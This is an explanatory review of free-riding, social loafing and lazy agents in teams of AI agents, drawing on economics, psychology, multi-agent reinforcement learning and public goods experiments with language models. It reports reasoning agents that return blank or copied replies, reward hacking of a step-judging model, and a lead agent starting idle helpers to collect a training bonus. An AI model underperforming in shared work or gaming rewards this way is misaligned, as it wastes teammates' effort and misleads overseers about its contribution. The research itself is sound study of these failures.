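# Free-riding, uneven contribution and loss of momentum in teams of AI agents with a shared objective

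## How groups with a common goal lose effort

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned policy, that acts repeatedly. It receives information, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the prompt, the tools, the turns and usually a memory. Developers now often run several agents on the same job. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes teams of language models that coordinate by splitting up a task, specialising in roles and exchanging messages, and reports that several leading AI developers are deploying such teams for coding.

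Teams of AI agents with a shared objective can work in parallel and check one another, but they also show problems familiar from human organisations. One agent may do most of the work while others idle or copy. Two agents may do the same job, or each may leave it to the other. Sometimes all the agents stay busy writing plans and status reports without getting closer to the goal. Several terms for these problems come from the study of people. Free-riding means contributing less than one's share while benefiting from what others contribute. Social loafing is the fall in individual effort when people work in a group rather than alone. Loss of momentum is a looser term for work that slows, stops or turns into activity that no longer advances the goal. All three terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause.

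Why a group loses effort depends partly on how it came to have a shared objective. The simplest way is for a person to write the same goal into every agent's prompt. If the group then fails, the models' weights (the numbers that training sets) do not change. A designer can instead build the goal into training. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in response to a numerical reward, and the designer can give every agent the same reward for the team's result. The third way is to have the agents play a game whose rules compute payoffs from the players' combined actions. Some games give all players the same payoff. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally, but they keep whatever they hold back, so each also has a private interest. For a language model that has not trained on the game, this private interest, too, is only text in the prompt.

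### The free-rider argument

The standard economic explanation needs nothing more than a cost that each member bears alone. Suppose a team has N members, every unit of effort produces a benefit b for the team, the members split that benefit equally, and each unit costs the member who supplies it c. Then member i receives

payoff_i = (b/N) × total effort − c × own effort

Each extra unit of effort produces a benefit b for the team, shared equally among its N members, so it raises the contributor's own payoff by b/N and lowers it by c. If b is 3 and c is 1, a member of a team of two gains 1.5 and loses 1, so contributing leaves that member better off. In a team of six, the member gains only 0.5 and still loses 1, so contributing leaves that member worse off, even though the team as a whole gains 3 for the 1 that the member loses.

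Suppose a member who contributes one unit of effort loses c = 1, and the team gains b = 3, split equally among its N members. In a team of six, each member ends up with 2 if everyone contributes one unit, but a member who holds back while the other five contribute ends up with 2.5. Holding back leaves a member better off whatever the others do, so six self-interested members all hold back and get nothing. Self-interest leaves everyone worse off in this way whenever c is larger than b/N but smaller than b, which with these numbers means any team of more than three.

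In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that unless a group is quite small, or some coercion or special device intervenes, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". His book made this reasoning central to the study of groups, and Elinor Ostrom, who quotes the passage, notes that it became known as the zero contribution thesis. Put that strongly, the thesis is wrong about people. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which typically 30% to 70% of subjects cooperate where self-interest predicts they will not.

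Olson's claim about size is also in dispute. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argues that it conflicts with the empirical research and that the theory is at fault. The claim depends on dividing b by N, which is right for a sum of money, since each member's share shrinks as the group grows, but wrong for something like a repaired piece of shared software, which each member can use in full however many others use it. A contributor's return from the repair stays at b, so a larger team does not weaken the incentive in this way.

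Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, examined how a contract could address free-riding. In the basic model, nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, explain that the members' shares must add up to exactly that total. If members share output equally, would rather avoid effort and care only about their own gain, they all shirk. Holmstrom's solution is a principal, an outside party who sets the pay and does not have to distribute everything the team produces.

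Suppose a principal promises each member of the six-member team 3 if total output reaches 18, and nothing if it falls short. A member who withholds one unit now saves 1 and loses 3. The threat depends on the principal keeping the 15 that the other five produced, because the members would divide it if left to themselves. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that such contracts do not generally produce the best effort levels among people who dislike risk. For AI agents in training, one obstacle disappears because rewards are only numbers, and the designer need not make them add up to what the team produced. Methods of credit assignment, which work out how much each agent contributed, use this freedom.

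### Lost motivation and lost coordination

A group can produce less than the sum of what its members could produce alone, even when nobody is shirking. People pulling on a rope as hard as they can still waste force if they pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions. Psychologists first separated the effects of poor coordination and reduced effort experimentally in the 1970s, working from data almost a century old.

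Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, gathered the data in the 1880s and published them in 1913. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) traced his original report and corrected the frequent description of him as a German psychologist. He mainly wanted to compare methods of pushing and pulling a load, and the difference between individuals and groups was a secondary interest. His figures reached psychology through a German summary published in 1927. One man alone pulled 63 kg on average, three together pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg, less than half of what eight men would pull separately. Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to poor coordination, although he knew that motivation might play a part.

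The psychologist Ivan Steiner later used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group could produce and what it does produce, which has two components. Coordination loss is output lost to duplicated, conflicting or badly timed work, even though every member is trying. Motivation loss is output lost because members try less.

In *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974), Ingham, Levinger and colleagues measured reduced effort separately from coordination loss. They first repeated Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment with 17 groups of six students. Pairs pulled at 91% of their members' solo strength, threes at 82% and sixes at 78%. They then blindfolded 36 new subjects and surrounded each with assistants who swayed the rope and grunted but did not pull. Each subject believed others were pulling too but always pulled alone, so poor timing could not weaken the pull. Effort still fell to 85%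 with two imagined partners, then levelled off at 86% with five. Reduced effort therefore accounts for 15 of the 18 points lost in groups of three. In groups of six it accounts for 14 of 22, so coordination loss could account for more of the drop.

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) tested group effort with clapping and shouting instead of rope-pulling, and coined the term social loafing. When asked to make as much noise as they could, pairs of students produced 71% of their combined solo output, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. In a second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so the experimenters could tell one student that five others would shout with him while telling the rest that he would shout alone. This setup also fixed a weakness in the rope study, where people who weren't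 pulling watched those who were, so smaller groups had larger audiences.

Students who believed that one other person was shouting with them reached 82% of their solo intensity, and those who believed five others were reached 74%. Real pairs reached 66% and real groups of six 36%. Latane and colleagues concluded that about half of the loss came from loafing and half from poor coordination. That is close for pairs, but in groups of six, by simple subtraction, loafing accounts for 26 points and poor coordination for 38, so coordination makes up more of the loss as the group grows.

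The researchers offered three explanations for the loafing. People may think the others are slacking and cut their own effort to keep things fair. They may aim to make enough noise rather than as much as possible, though the researchers thought this unlikely because they had repeated the instruction so often. Or the link between effort and consequence may weaken because nobody can tell who did what. For this third explanation, the researchers cited Olson and arrived at the same 1/N incentive. If it is right, making each person's output identifiable should restore effort.

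Later work largely supported this. In *Social Loafing*, a meta-analysis of 78 studies, Karau and Williams (1993) found a moderate average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which appeared across many kinds of task. People loafed less when others could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task was meaningful to them, when they had something distinctive to add, and when they valued the group. They also loafed less when they expected their co-workers to perform badly, which suggests that people at least sometimes compensate for weak colleagues rather than slackening to match them.

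### Why an AI agent might do the same

Very little of this psychology carries over directly. A language model does not tire or hold back effort in one trial to save it for another. Yu and Pant treat computing resources as the private cost in a team of AI agents, but the developer pays for them. Unless training penalises long outputs or the model is prompted to economise, c in the formula is zero for the agent, so any useful contribution is worth making in a team of any size. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, decline to apply the human categories of loafer and free-rider to language models because, they argue, these categories rest on social and cognitive mechanisms that the models do not share.

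The number of tokens (word fragments) a language model reads and writes is the obvious measure of its effort, but it measures activity rather than contribution. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) applied this measure to teams built from ten different models, with ten repetitions each. Some teams generated large amounts of code and completed none of the task. Contribution has to be measured in other ways, such as by correct answers, accepted code or money raised.

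And yet groups of AI agents do show idleness, copying and fading work. At least four causes could produce them.

The most familiar cause is **a private payoff**. If the prompt tells an agent to maximise its own points, and the rules let it keep the points it does not contribute, the agent faces the problem Olson described. An agent that holds back is then doing what the prompt asked, and better reasoning may make it hold back more reliably. Changing the payoffs tests this explanation. If contributions rise without any encouragement once b/N exceeds c, or once the private payoff is removed, incentives were reducing them.

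**A reward that does not distinguish contributors** can have a similar effect even without a private payoff. Suppose two agents in training receive the same reward whenever the team succeeds, and one learns the task first. The other then receives the reward even when it does nothing, and the learning process strengthens whichever actions came before the reward. This resembles the weakened link between effort and consequence that Latane and colleagues described, except that the second agent is not tempted to slack. It would gain from helping, but the training signal does not separate its contribution from its teammate's clearly enough for it to learn this. The problem can arise only while agents are learning, although the resulting behaviour may persist afterwards.

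Most language-model agents today were not trained with their teammates and share a goal only because a prompt gives them one. **Habits from assistant training** are a more likely source of trouble for them. Developers train these models largely to answer a person's request and then wait for the next one, and human raters have tended to favour agreeable answers. When several such models work together with no person present, each may wait for an instruction that none of the others will give, or endorse a teammate's plan instead of testing it.

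Some recent work classifies this agreeableness as loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) starts from the finding that people's effort falls as teams grow, and measures what it calls cognitive loafing. Its agents exchange no live messages, much as the 1970s experiments used imagined partners. But it tests whether a model gives up its own reasoning to comply with a group's consensus, which is different from making less effort. A person can shout half-heartedly without agreeing with anyone, and a model can write a long argument for an answer it has copied. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) fit one curve to both human groups and language models, but a shared curve is not evidence of a shared cause. If habit is responsible, the behaviour should appear where no payoff is at stake, differ between models with different training,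 and respond to a changed role or a reminder.

The last possible cause is **coordination loss**, in which every agent works but their work conflicts. Two agents fix the same fault, or one builds on a file that another has just rewritten. Each agent stays busy but produces less useful output, and stronger incentives would only produce more conflicts. Dividing the work more clearly and giving agents better information about what others are doing should help, up to a point. Heo and colleagues ran teams of four agents in a cooking game and prompted some of them to identify which teammate was causing any breakdown. In teams where no teammate was at fault, that instruction cut performance by 37.5%. Making individual contributions visible is the classic remedy for loafing in human teams, but here the monitoring used up capacity needed for cooking.

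## Lazy agents trained on one shared reward

A team can end up with an idle member even when no member gains by idling. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this years before teams of language models became common. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called it the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds where each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. Both agents received the team's score as their reward, no matter which of them had earned it.

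In a task called Fetch, both players start on one side of a map and must bring back objects from the other side. The team scores 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and the players can then repeat the trip. The best plan is to stagger the trips so that one player reaches the pick-up point as the other gets home. On one map, a single narrow corridor joins the two sides, so a player who wanders into it at the wrong moment can block a teammate on the way back.

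The obvious way to train such a pair is to have a single learner take in both players' views and pick both players' moves. Sunehag and colleagues found that this approach led to inefficient policies with one active player and one lazy one. They suggest that one player happens to learn something useful first. Training then discourages the other player from experimenting, because its experiments mostly get in the first player's way and lower the team's score.

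### Why a common reward has this effect

A reinforcement learner has to try actions, often at random, and this lowers the team's reward more when a teammate is already competent. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Suppose A scores from 60% of its shots and B, who has had less luck so far, from 10%. Each time B shoots instead of passing to A, the team can expect 0.1 goals instead of 0.6, so B learns not to shoot. With practice B might become as good as A, and a team with two scorers would beat a team with one. But the team would score fewer goals while B practised, and training responds only to rewards already received.

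When the agents learn separately, each with its own network, B may also receive 5 points while turning in circles because A, out of B's sight, has made a delivery in Fetch. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards. If A always behaved in the same way, the random variation in its results would average out over enough episodes, but A is learning too, so the conditions B is learning in keep changing. The problem is worse in larger teams because most of the rewards an agent receives have nothing to do with its own actions.

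A larger reward can lead a free-rider to contribute if it outweighs the agent's private reason to hold back, but B has no such reason. If a goal counts double, the values of A's and B's shots both double, so B still learns to pass.

### Giving each agent its own signal

Sunehag and colleagues kept the common reward and changed how the agents learn from it. Their method builds on Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward that will follow if an agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. They assumed that the team's Q-value is approximately a sum with one term per agent:

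Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_N

Each Q_i depends only on what agent i has observed and done. Nobody specifies how to split the total. Training compares Q_total with the rewards the team receives and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error. When player 1 is about to make a delivery in Fetch, often only player 1 can see it coming, so only Q_1 can rise in anticipation. After training, each term mostly rose before its own player's pick-ups and deliveries, although the game never reported who had scored. Each agent can then act alone by choosing the action with the highest Q_i, because the choices that maximise every term also maximise the sum.

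Across seven tasks, with ten training runs for each method and task, the agents with this value decomposition did much better than both the single central learner and the separate learners. But on the one-corridor map of Fetch, value decomposition alone still produced a lazy agent. The problem went away when both players used the same network weights, and when each player also had a label identifying its role, the pair learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights helps because whatever one player learns, the other learns too, so neither can fall behind. But it caused problems when the players needed to behave differently, as in a task called Checkers, where one player earned ten times as much per apple as the other.

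A more direct approach is to work out what the team would have achieved without a given agent, and reward the agent with the difference:

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

A difference reward gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces difference rewards to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. Suppose a team earns 1 for each item it collects, and agent A collects nine items while agent B collects one. A common reward gives each agent 10. Without A the team would have earned 1, and without B it would have earned 9, so difference rewards give A 9 and B 1.

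The difference reward doesn't change B's incentive to work. Under the common reward B receives 10 if it collects its item and 9 if it idles, and under the difference reward it receives 1 or 0, so working adds 1 to B's reward either way. But if A collects between five and thirteen items depending on the episode, the common reward varies by up to eight points because of A alone, which makes the effect of B's single item hard to detect. The difference reward removes this noise by subtracting A's items, however many there were.

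The difficulty is finding out what would have happened without B. A designer with a simulator can replay the episode once for every agent, which multiplies the computing bill. An agent also can't always just vanish from a simulation, so the designer has to pick a default action for it to take instead, and the right default is often unclear. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed both difficulties with a method known as COMA. They train a critic, a network that sees the full state of the game and every agent's action, and estimates the team's Q-value. The critic exists only during training. For each agent it supplies an advantage, a number that says how much better the chosen action was than the agent's usual behaviour:

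Advantage_i = Q(all actions) − Σ_u π_i(u) × Q(others' actions unchanged, agent i does u)

Here π_i(u) is the probability that agent i picks action u, so the term after the minus sign is the average outcome over agent i's possible actions, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

In the ten-item example, suppose B is equally likely to collect its item or idle. The team total is 10 if B collects and 9 if it idles, so the average is 9.5, and collecting has an advantage of +0.5 and idling −0.5. Without such a baseline, training would strengthen both actions, since a large positive reward follows either one. The method can also help an agent that is already lazy. If B idles 99 times in 100, the average falls to 9.01, so collecting has an advantage of +0.99 on the rare occasions when B does it.

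Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with each unit controlled by a separate agent that had a sharply reduced field of view. COMA significantly outperformed other methods that train agents with a critic, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had access to the whole state.

### When agents need each other

Difference rewards work in the ten-item example because A's items and B's items add up. Suppose instead that A and B can lift a crate worth 10 only if they lift together. If either one stops, the team gets nothing, so each has a difference reward of 10, and the two rewards add up to twice what the team earned. That does no harm once both are lifting, but while A stays idle, B's attempt to lift earns 0 − 0 = 0, the same as doing nothing. An accurate COMA critic produces the same result, because the calculation holds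 A's action fixed. The agents can therefore learn only from attempts that coincide. If each tries independently one time in a hundred, their attempts coincide one time in ten thousand.

Spare agents cause the opposite problem. If three agents lift a crate that needs only two, the team would still have succeeded without any one of them, so all three receive zero. The Shapley value, the standard solution from game theory, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. With three lifters, the second to arrive makes the lift possible. Each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each gets 3.33. The computation grows quickly with team size, since ten agents can assemble in more than 3.6 million orders.

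Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, tried to detect lazy agents without computing each agent's contribution. In one test, four agents hunt two prey on a 14 × 14 grid. At least two agents must act together to catch a prey, but all four receive 5 points for the catch, even those far away from it. Pina and colleagues multiply the team reward each agent receives by 1 or 0. An agent gets a 1 only if the team has just caught a prey and the agent had a prey in view on the previous step.

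The factor is based on Granger causality, a concept from economics. One data series Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. In a team, an agent deserves credit if its observations help to predict the team's reward. Pina and colleagues wrote the rule for the hunting game by hand, then trained a network to detect such relations automatically. They report that punishing lazy agents in this way improved the teams' results and the agents' individual abilities.

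A third hunter at a catch keeps its credit under this rule, whereas a difference reward would give it zero. But the hand-written rule doesn't distinguish hunting from watching, so an agent that stands still with a prey in view collects the full reward when two others make the catch. The rule also doesn't help agents that have never made a catch together, because it only removes rewards and they have none.

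### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

By 2025 researchers were training pairs of language models on a shared reward, and the lazy-agent problem appeared there too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems through conversation between two agents. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same model weights and differ only in their prompts.

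ReMA trains the pair with a version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The pair attempts the same question several times, and training makes attempts that score above the average for that question more likely and those below it less likely. The only reward is for the final answer, and every turn in an attempt receives the same credit, whichever agent wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues found that the trained reasoning agent often returned a blank, or summarised or copied what the planner had written. In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but overlooked the second E, so its opening message gave 7!/2! = 2520 instead of the correct 1260. The reasoning agent returned nothing, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent then wrote 2520. In a conversation after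 Zhang and colleagues had improved the training, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and answered correctly.

This surprised the researchers, who had expected turn-taking to discourage laziness because a blank reply leaves the other agent with less to work from, and the harm should compound. The result also shows that sharing weights does not always prevent laziness. Sunehag and colleagues had fixed their lazy agent by giving both players the same network, but ReMA's agents already share one, and their different prompts are enough to make it act as both an active planner and a passive reasoner.

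To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and compared its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely change, the blocked message had little influence. In the untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

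The scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, are much weaker evidence. The untrained pair solved 75.0% and the ReMA pair 74.4%. That difference of 0.6 points is three problems, and sampling error on a test of this size is about two points. Across all seven benchmarks in the study, ReMA training raised the 7-billion-parameter pair's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. Training a single agent gave a higher average, 55.1%. The case for laziness therefore rests mainly on the influence measurements, which show how strongly one message affects the next but not whether the effect is good. A confidently stated mistake that misleads the planner would count as highly influential.

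A prompt that forbade empty or trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and brought the MATH500 score to 75.6%, six problems more than ReMA. The prompt also told the planner not to work out the final answer itself. In the ELLIPSE conversation, the planner had done the whole calculation before the reasoning agent's first turn, so some of what looks like laziness in one agent may be the result of the other agent doing its job.

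### Repairing the training

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides the credit for each turn by T, the number of turns in the attempt, so that long conversations don't dominate training. Suppose two attempts start with the same message and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If every turn has equal credit before the division, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the early finish twice as strongly. More generally, they prove that the shorter attempt has the larger effect at a given turn unless the longer attempt's contribution there, before the division, is at least T_long/T_short times as large. They also found that in the first 20 steps of training, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others.

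The theorem explains less than Zhang and colleagues claim. They argue that when a short and a long attempt both fail, the bias still favours the short one because training penalises it less. Their formula implies the reverse, since a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by four. The division gives short attempts more weight whether they succeed or fail. GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so if short attempts succeed exactly as often as long ones, the pushes up and down on short attempts should roughly cancel. A drift towards short conversations needs another cause, such as short attempts succeeding more often early in training.

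Their replacement for ReMA, called Dr. MAMR, changes three things:

- It drops the division by T.
- It adds a signal for influence to each turn's credit. The training software measures how the probability of the next message changes when it hides the current one, then averages the result over similar messages from other attempts, so that the estimate reflects the idea and not one particular wording. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", because it borrows the idea of averaging over many situations. It does not compute Shapley values.
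- It lets the reasoning agent write a restart marker, discard its earlier work and begin again.

When both agents contribute, conversations get longer, and language models in long conversations tend to stick with their early mistakes. Restarts are meant to counter this. To decide whether a restart was worthwhile, the software hides the reasoning agent's messages from before the restart and recalculates the probability of the final answer. If the answer was right, the restart earns +1 if hiding those messages makes the answer more probable and −1 if less probable. For a wrong answer, the signs are reversed.

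Dr. MAMR scored 78.4% on MATH500 (78.6% in the study's main results), about 20 problems more than ReMA. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, it reached 58.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of the single trained agent's 55.1%, and 62.5% against 58.1% with a 14-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the smaller model's training:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
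|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Division by T restored | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| No influence signal | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| No restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Every removal lowered every score, and the influence signal mattered at least as much as the division by T on all four tests. Some of the drops are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 20.0% to 13.3% is a difference of two problems. The comparison with ReMA also isn't entirely even, because the model rarely restarted by itself and Zhang and colleagues first had to train it on examples they had prepared with GPT-4o.

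Dr. MAMR's training also stayed stable with the 7-billion-parameter model, while ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps. But finer credit doesn't guarantee stability. When Zhang and colleagues instead added a score for every turn from a separate model that judges reasoning steps, training collapsed after only 30 training steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn higher scores from the judge without reasoning any better.

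### Larger teams of language models

Later researchers agree that the problem exists but disagree about how much it matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, lists the lazy agent among five recurring failures of trained language-model teams. Another failure on its list comes from rewarding teamwork directly. If a lead agent gets a bonus during training for running helpers in parallel, it may start helpers that do nothing useful to collect the bonus.

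Whether individual credit helps seems to depend on team size. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares a shared reward with signals designed to isolate each agent's contribution. In teams of three, the individual signals brought no benefit. Over seven training runs each, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with the alternatives. In teams of nine, agents trained on a variant of the individual signal learned faster and beat agents trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. This fits the argument about noise, because under a shared reward each agent's signal includes the luck of all the others. Before training, the noise in an estimate based on removing one agent was 41% of the shared reward's noise with three agents, but only 9% with nine.

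*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that divides credit more finely still. It rewards parts of a message separately, because one message may combine a useful fact, a repetition and a question. Early in training the model rarely asks useful questions, so the method adds a few demonstrations of them.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to these methods. It trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run as an organisation, with a chief executive agent that hires up to eight specialists. Every word that any member writes receives the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward, with no estimate of who contributed what. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, averaged across organisations of several sizes and the model working alone.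 After training, the full organisation beat the single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

Besides using equal credit, Zarov and colleagues penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. In several environments where an organisation could lose points as well as gain them, they also excluded attempts that earned nothing, because doing nothing scores better than a loss and they wanted to discourage inaction. A higher team score does not prove that every member did its share of the work. On the benchmarks where the organisation had a gain, a single agent that had to write as many words as the whole organisation recovered about four fifths of it. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

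Work was also uneven inside these organisations. In software projects, the specialist that the chief executive appointed as lead engineer made twice as many production tool calls (calls that build the product) as the others. The other specialists spent 31% of their calls on coordination, compared with the lead's 6.5%. Part of the gap in output is therefore a division of labour, and output alone would overstate how lazy the other specialists were. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67% during training.

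In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found a case where a shared reward prevents idleness. They gave each of four agents a private number and asked the team for a complete sorted list. The team succeeded if any one agent submitted it. Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on a single broadcast from each agent, and teams succeeded 93% of the time. The models were very small and they trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. The contrast with ReMA still makes sense, because a planner can finish a problem without the reasoning agent, but a list with a missing number is always wrong. The four agents were also copies of one model, with no assigned roles and with names that changed at random, so training could not teach one of them to idle while the others worked.

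When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent only for submitting its own correct list, success fell to 13%. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so sending it no longer brought the agent any reward. More and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them. In a second task, a maze search that any agent could complete alone, the individual reward did about as well as the shared one, because a teammate's report could help an agent without either giving anything up.

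## Reasoning models that free-ride in public goods games

An agent in a public goods game gains by holding back, because it keeps whatever it doesn't contribute, whereas the lazy agents that reinforcement learning produces gain nothing by idling. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with language models. They found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than ordinary ones. The runs took place between January and March 2025, so the results are for models that developers have since replaced several times.

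### One round of the game

Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. The design comes from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people. At the start of each round, every agent joins one of two groups, called institutions. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its institution's pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the members, whatever each put in.

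Every agent also has a second set of 20 tokens. In one institution, members keep them. In the other, the sanctioning institution, members see what everyone contributed and can spend these tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent costs the giver 1 and adds 1 to the recipient's payoff as a reward or subtracts 3 as a punishment.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, contribute everything and sanction nobody, the pot of 140 tokens grows to 224 and each agent receives 32. Each also keeps its second 20 tokens, so it ends the round with 52. If one agent contributes nothing, the pot of 120 grows to 192 and each share falls to 27.4. The six contributors then end with 47.4, while the free-rider, which also kept its first 20 tokens, ends with 67.4. An agent gains by free-riding because each token it contributes returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, tokens to it. But if all seven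 free-ride, each ends with 40 tokens instead of the 52 it would have had if all had contributed.

Punishment can reverse this. The free-rider gained 15.4 tokens by holding back. If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. But each punisher spends a token and gets nothing back in that round, so a self-interested agent would rather free-ride on enforcement too, leaving the punishing to others.

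The agents could not talk to each other. Each saw its own last five rounds and an anonymous record of everyone's choices and payoffs. The software changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or track a particular offender.

### What the agents did

The first four models in the table below are ordinary models, and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding. The last three columns show how often agents free-rode, how often they chose the sanctioning institution, and what they earned.

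| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding | Chose sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
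| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Most figures are averages over five runs. The researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, so those two rows are much less certain.

The averages don't show how contributions changed over the 15 rounds. The four ordinary models built up to high contributions and stayed there. Groups of o1-mini agents left the sanctioning institution and contributed less and less, until they gave nothing. At the low and medium settings, o3-mini contributed about the same amount each round, often 10 tokens, regardless of results. The two models with a single run went back and forth between contributing and holding back.

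The decline in o1-mini's contributions resembles that of people, who in experiments without sanctions typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as they see others free-ride. But language models don't generally follow this pattern. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round, four-player game on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, and contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo's explanation is that these models do not revise their expectations of the other players during the game, so their contributions don't fall as people's do.

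Contributing more did not always mean earning more. The o3-mini agents at the high setting contributed 12.6 tokens each on average but earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Under the game's rules, only punishment can explain this loss, because each punishment token destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's, while a reward token moves from one agent to another. Every model gave out more rewards than punishments, while the people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward and contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

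### Was reasoning the cause?

The comparison alone cannot settle whether reasoning causes free-riding, because the two groups of models differ in much besides reasoning. For example, all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. In o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changed, the average contribution rose with more reasoning, though the highest average comes from a single run.

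Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the effect more directly. In their one-round game, four players each contribute all their points or none, and the software doubles the pot. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers had it work through five or six steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision cut the rate by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the paper's example the fifth step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so this method gave the model a goal as well as more time to think.

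They also compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions or counterparts from the same developer, with 100 trials each:

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 |

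The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but the gap ranged from 6 to 98 trials. Even without special reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 contributed about as rarely as o1, although it never free-rode in the sanctions game. The effect of reasoning depends heavily on the model and the setting.

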